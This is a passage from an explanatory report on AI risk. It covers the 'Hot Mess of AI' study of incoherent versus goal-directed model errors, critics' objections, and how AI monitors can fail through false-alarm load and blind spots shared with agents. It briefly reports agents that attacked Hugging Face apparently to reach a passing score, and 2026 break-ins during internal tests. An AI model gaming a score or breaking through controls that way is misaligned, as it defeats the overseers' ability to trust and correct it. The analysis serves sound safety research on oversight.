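The limits also do not apply inside AI companies. The break-ins of 2026 happened during internal tests, so no customer or regulator had the chance to refuse. Narayanan and Kapoor's account therefore works best for AI that an organisation buys, checks and keeps unchanged. Even for such AI, a slow rollout helps only if someone is looking for harm during it. Kapoor and colleagues also want society to prepare to withstand failures, and call this resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks.

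### The "hot mess" study

Future AI might fail by steadily pursuing the wrong goal or by behaving erratically. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tried to measure which of these is more likely. Most of them worked at Anthropic or in its fellowship program. They gave a model the same task many times, usually at least 30, and split its errors into two parts:

**Error = bias² + variance**

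Bias is the part of a model's error that stays the same across attempts, and variance is the part that changes. "Error-incoherence" is the share of error that comes from variance. Suppose two models each pass half of ten software tests on average. The first always passes the same five, so its errors are all bias and its incoherence is 0. The second has an even chance of passing each test on every attempt. Its average error is 0.5, with 0.25 from bias and 0.25 from variance, so its incoherence is 0.5.

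The study used Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Alibaba's Qwen3 models. The tasks included science and general knowledge questions, repairs to real software, and questions about a model's attitude to safety.

The most consistent result was that errors became more incoherent as models reasoned longer or took more actions. Harder questions need more reasoning, which could have explained this, so Hägele and colleagues also compared long and short attempts at the same question. The longer attempts had much higher incoherence but similar accuracy.

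Model size had a less consistent effect. Larger Qwen3 models made errors that were more coherent on easy questions, but on the hardest ones incoherence stayed level or rose, and that trend was noisy. In a separate experiment, Hägele and colleagues trained small models to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. As the models got larger, bias fell much faster than variance, meaning that they learned the correct target sooner than they learned to reach it reliably.

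Hägele and colleagues forecast from these results that AI will sometimes cause "industrial accidents" through unpredictable misbehaviour, but that it is less likely to pursue a misaligned goal consistently. Their summary gives the example of an AI that means to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted reading French poetry, and the plant melts down.

Critics object that the measure describes the mix of errors, not their number or severity. A model that almost never fails can score as highly incoherent, while a broken one that always gives the same wrong answer scores as perfectly coherent. They also argue that long, hard tasks naturally produce more ordinary slips, so a rising share of inconsistent errors is weak evidence about a model's goals. A model that cannot answer a science question lacks ability, not a good aim, and one with a hidden bad aim might answer every test question correctly.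 These objections seriously weaken the forecast about goals, but not the finding about long tasks. Hägele and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs tasks with a known right answer, which limits what it can reveal about hidden aims.

The forecast has another problem when agents act in very large numbers. Suppose an agent buys electricity for a grid, and each purchase is off by about 100 units in a random direction, plus one extra unit every time. By the study's measure, its errors are 99.99% incoherent. Over a million purchases, the random errors mostly cancel, leaving about 100,000 units too many or too few, but the extra units add up to a million. A bias too small to notice in one action can become the main problem when copies act millions of times. In the study, averaging up to 32 answers to the same question had a version of this effect, reducing the variance and leaving the bias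 unchanged.

Random errors do not always cancel. If an agent deletes a company's files, a good decision elsewhere does not undo the loss. Scattered accidents are also hard to learn from, because if each one is different, people may never see the *k* similar cases they need to recognise a pattern. An operator can still notice that accidents in general are becoming more common.

Evidence from later in 2026 is mixed. Agents worked towards a single theorem for eleven days, which does not look like a hot mess, but Lean rejected their wrong steps, and Hägele and colleagues expected that kind of error correction to reduce incoherence. The agents that attacked Hugging Face apparently shared one aim, a passing score, which resembles consistent pursuit of a badly chosen goal more than random misbehaviour. Hägele and colleagues had concluded that researchers should worry relatively more about goals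 that developers train into a model by mistake.

### Whether AI monitors can keep pace

Shah and colleagues accept that people alone cannot supervise a sufficiently powerful AI, especially at machine scale and speed, so their plan uses AI to help supervise it. A monitoring model can read as fast as an agent writes, and an operator can run as many monitors as agents if it pays for the computing power.

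The monitor's alarms still reach people at some point. If a company's agents take 10 million actions a day and its monitor wrongly flags one in 10,000, handling the 1,000 false alarms at ten minutes each would take 21 people working eight hours a day. If the number of actions grew 4.6 times in a year, as agent capacity recently did, the company would need 96 people. It could avoid hiring more by cutting the false alarm rate by the same factor, or by letting the monitor pause suspicious actions automatically and accepting some needless interruptions.

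Monitors may also share the agents' blind spots. Hägele and colleagues cite evidence, including *Great Models Think Alike and This Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), that the errors of larger and more capable models become highly alike. Suppose a monitor misses 1% of an agent's harmful actions when its errors are independent of the agent's. If the two models share a blind spot that covers 5% of those actions, the monitor misses about 6%. Adding a second monitor with independent errors would have reduced the 1% to 0.01%, but a second monitor with the same blind spot would still let at least 5% through. Operators therefore gain more from a different kind of check, such as a fixed limit on payments or a rule that a person must approve the deletion of data, than from another similar model.

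The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that frontier models are becoming harder to oversee. That makes simple limits more valuable, because they work even when no one understands the agent's reasoning.

Automated checks can work well when the standard is exact. Lean verified millions of lines that no person had time to read, and a separate program confirmed that the theorem the agents had proved matched the standard statement of Fermat's Last Theorem. No comparable program can confirm that a drug is safe for an embryo or that a chatbot is good for a lonely teenager.

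A monitor also cannot detect effects that have not happened yet. If a monitor had read every order and invoice at Grünenthal in 1958, it would have found only that the company was selling a popular sedative, thalidomide. Where harm takes months to appear, faster monitoring doesn't help, and the release still has to be slow.
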